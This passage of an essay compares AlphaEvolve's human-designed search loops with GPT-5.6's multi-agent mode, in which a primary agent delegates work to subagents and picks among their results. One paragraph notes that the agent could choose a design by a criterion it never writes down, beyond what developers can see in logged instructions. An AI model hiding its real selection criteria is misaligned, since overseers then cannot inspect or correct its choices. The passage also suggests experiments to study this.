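In AlphaEvolve, people decide in advance how the loop works and what counts as success. GPT-5.6's multi-agent mode leaves many of these decisions to the model. OpenAI describes a primary agent that delegates tasks to subagents working in parallel, then combines their results. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the subagents use the same model and tools as the primary agent, which can send them messages and follow-up tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to divide work this way, so part of the skill of running a loop is now in the model's weights.

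Not all such delegation is search. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks for three agents to review a proposed code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. These agents do different parts of one job. It would be search if the primary agent instead had three agents produce rival designs, compared them and kept the best. The alternatives would then come from separate runs of the model, and the primary agent would evaluate them and select one in its own reasoning.

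People keep some control over this kind of search. In OpenAI's system, a developer has to switch on the multi-agent mode and can limit how many subagents run at once. The developer of the system can also record and read the text instructions sent to subagents. But those instructions may not include the criterion that the primary agent actually uses to choose a design. It could ask for the fastest design and then choose one for a reason it never writes down. Limiting the number of subagents doesn't prevent this, and with the mode off, the model can still compare designs within its own chain of thought.

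A model can also write the loop itself. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as able to write and run small programs that coordinate tools, process intermediate results and choose the next action. If a model writes a script that tests 1,000 settings and keeps the fastest, its criterion is in readable code. People can inspect this search more easily than one in the model's activations. But unlike AlphaEvolve's users, they did not choose the criterion, so they have to check it before the script runs to prevent a bad result.

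A gain from a sampling loop that the model runs itself is more informative than a gain from ordinary parallel sampling, because the model's own judgement may contribute to it. But the improvements from ultra could come from dividing the work, higher coverage, or good choices by the primary agent. To separate these, researchers could give several agents the same task and compare the primary agent's choice with a majority vote, as in the self-evaluation test suggested earlier. They could then change the primary agent's instructions about what to prefer and see whether its choices change to match.
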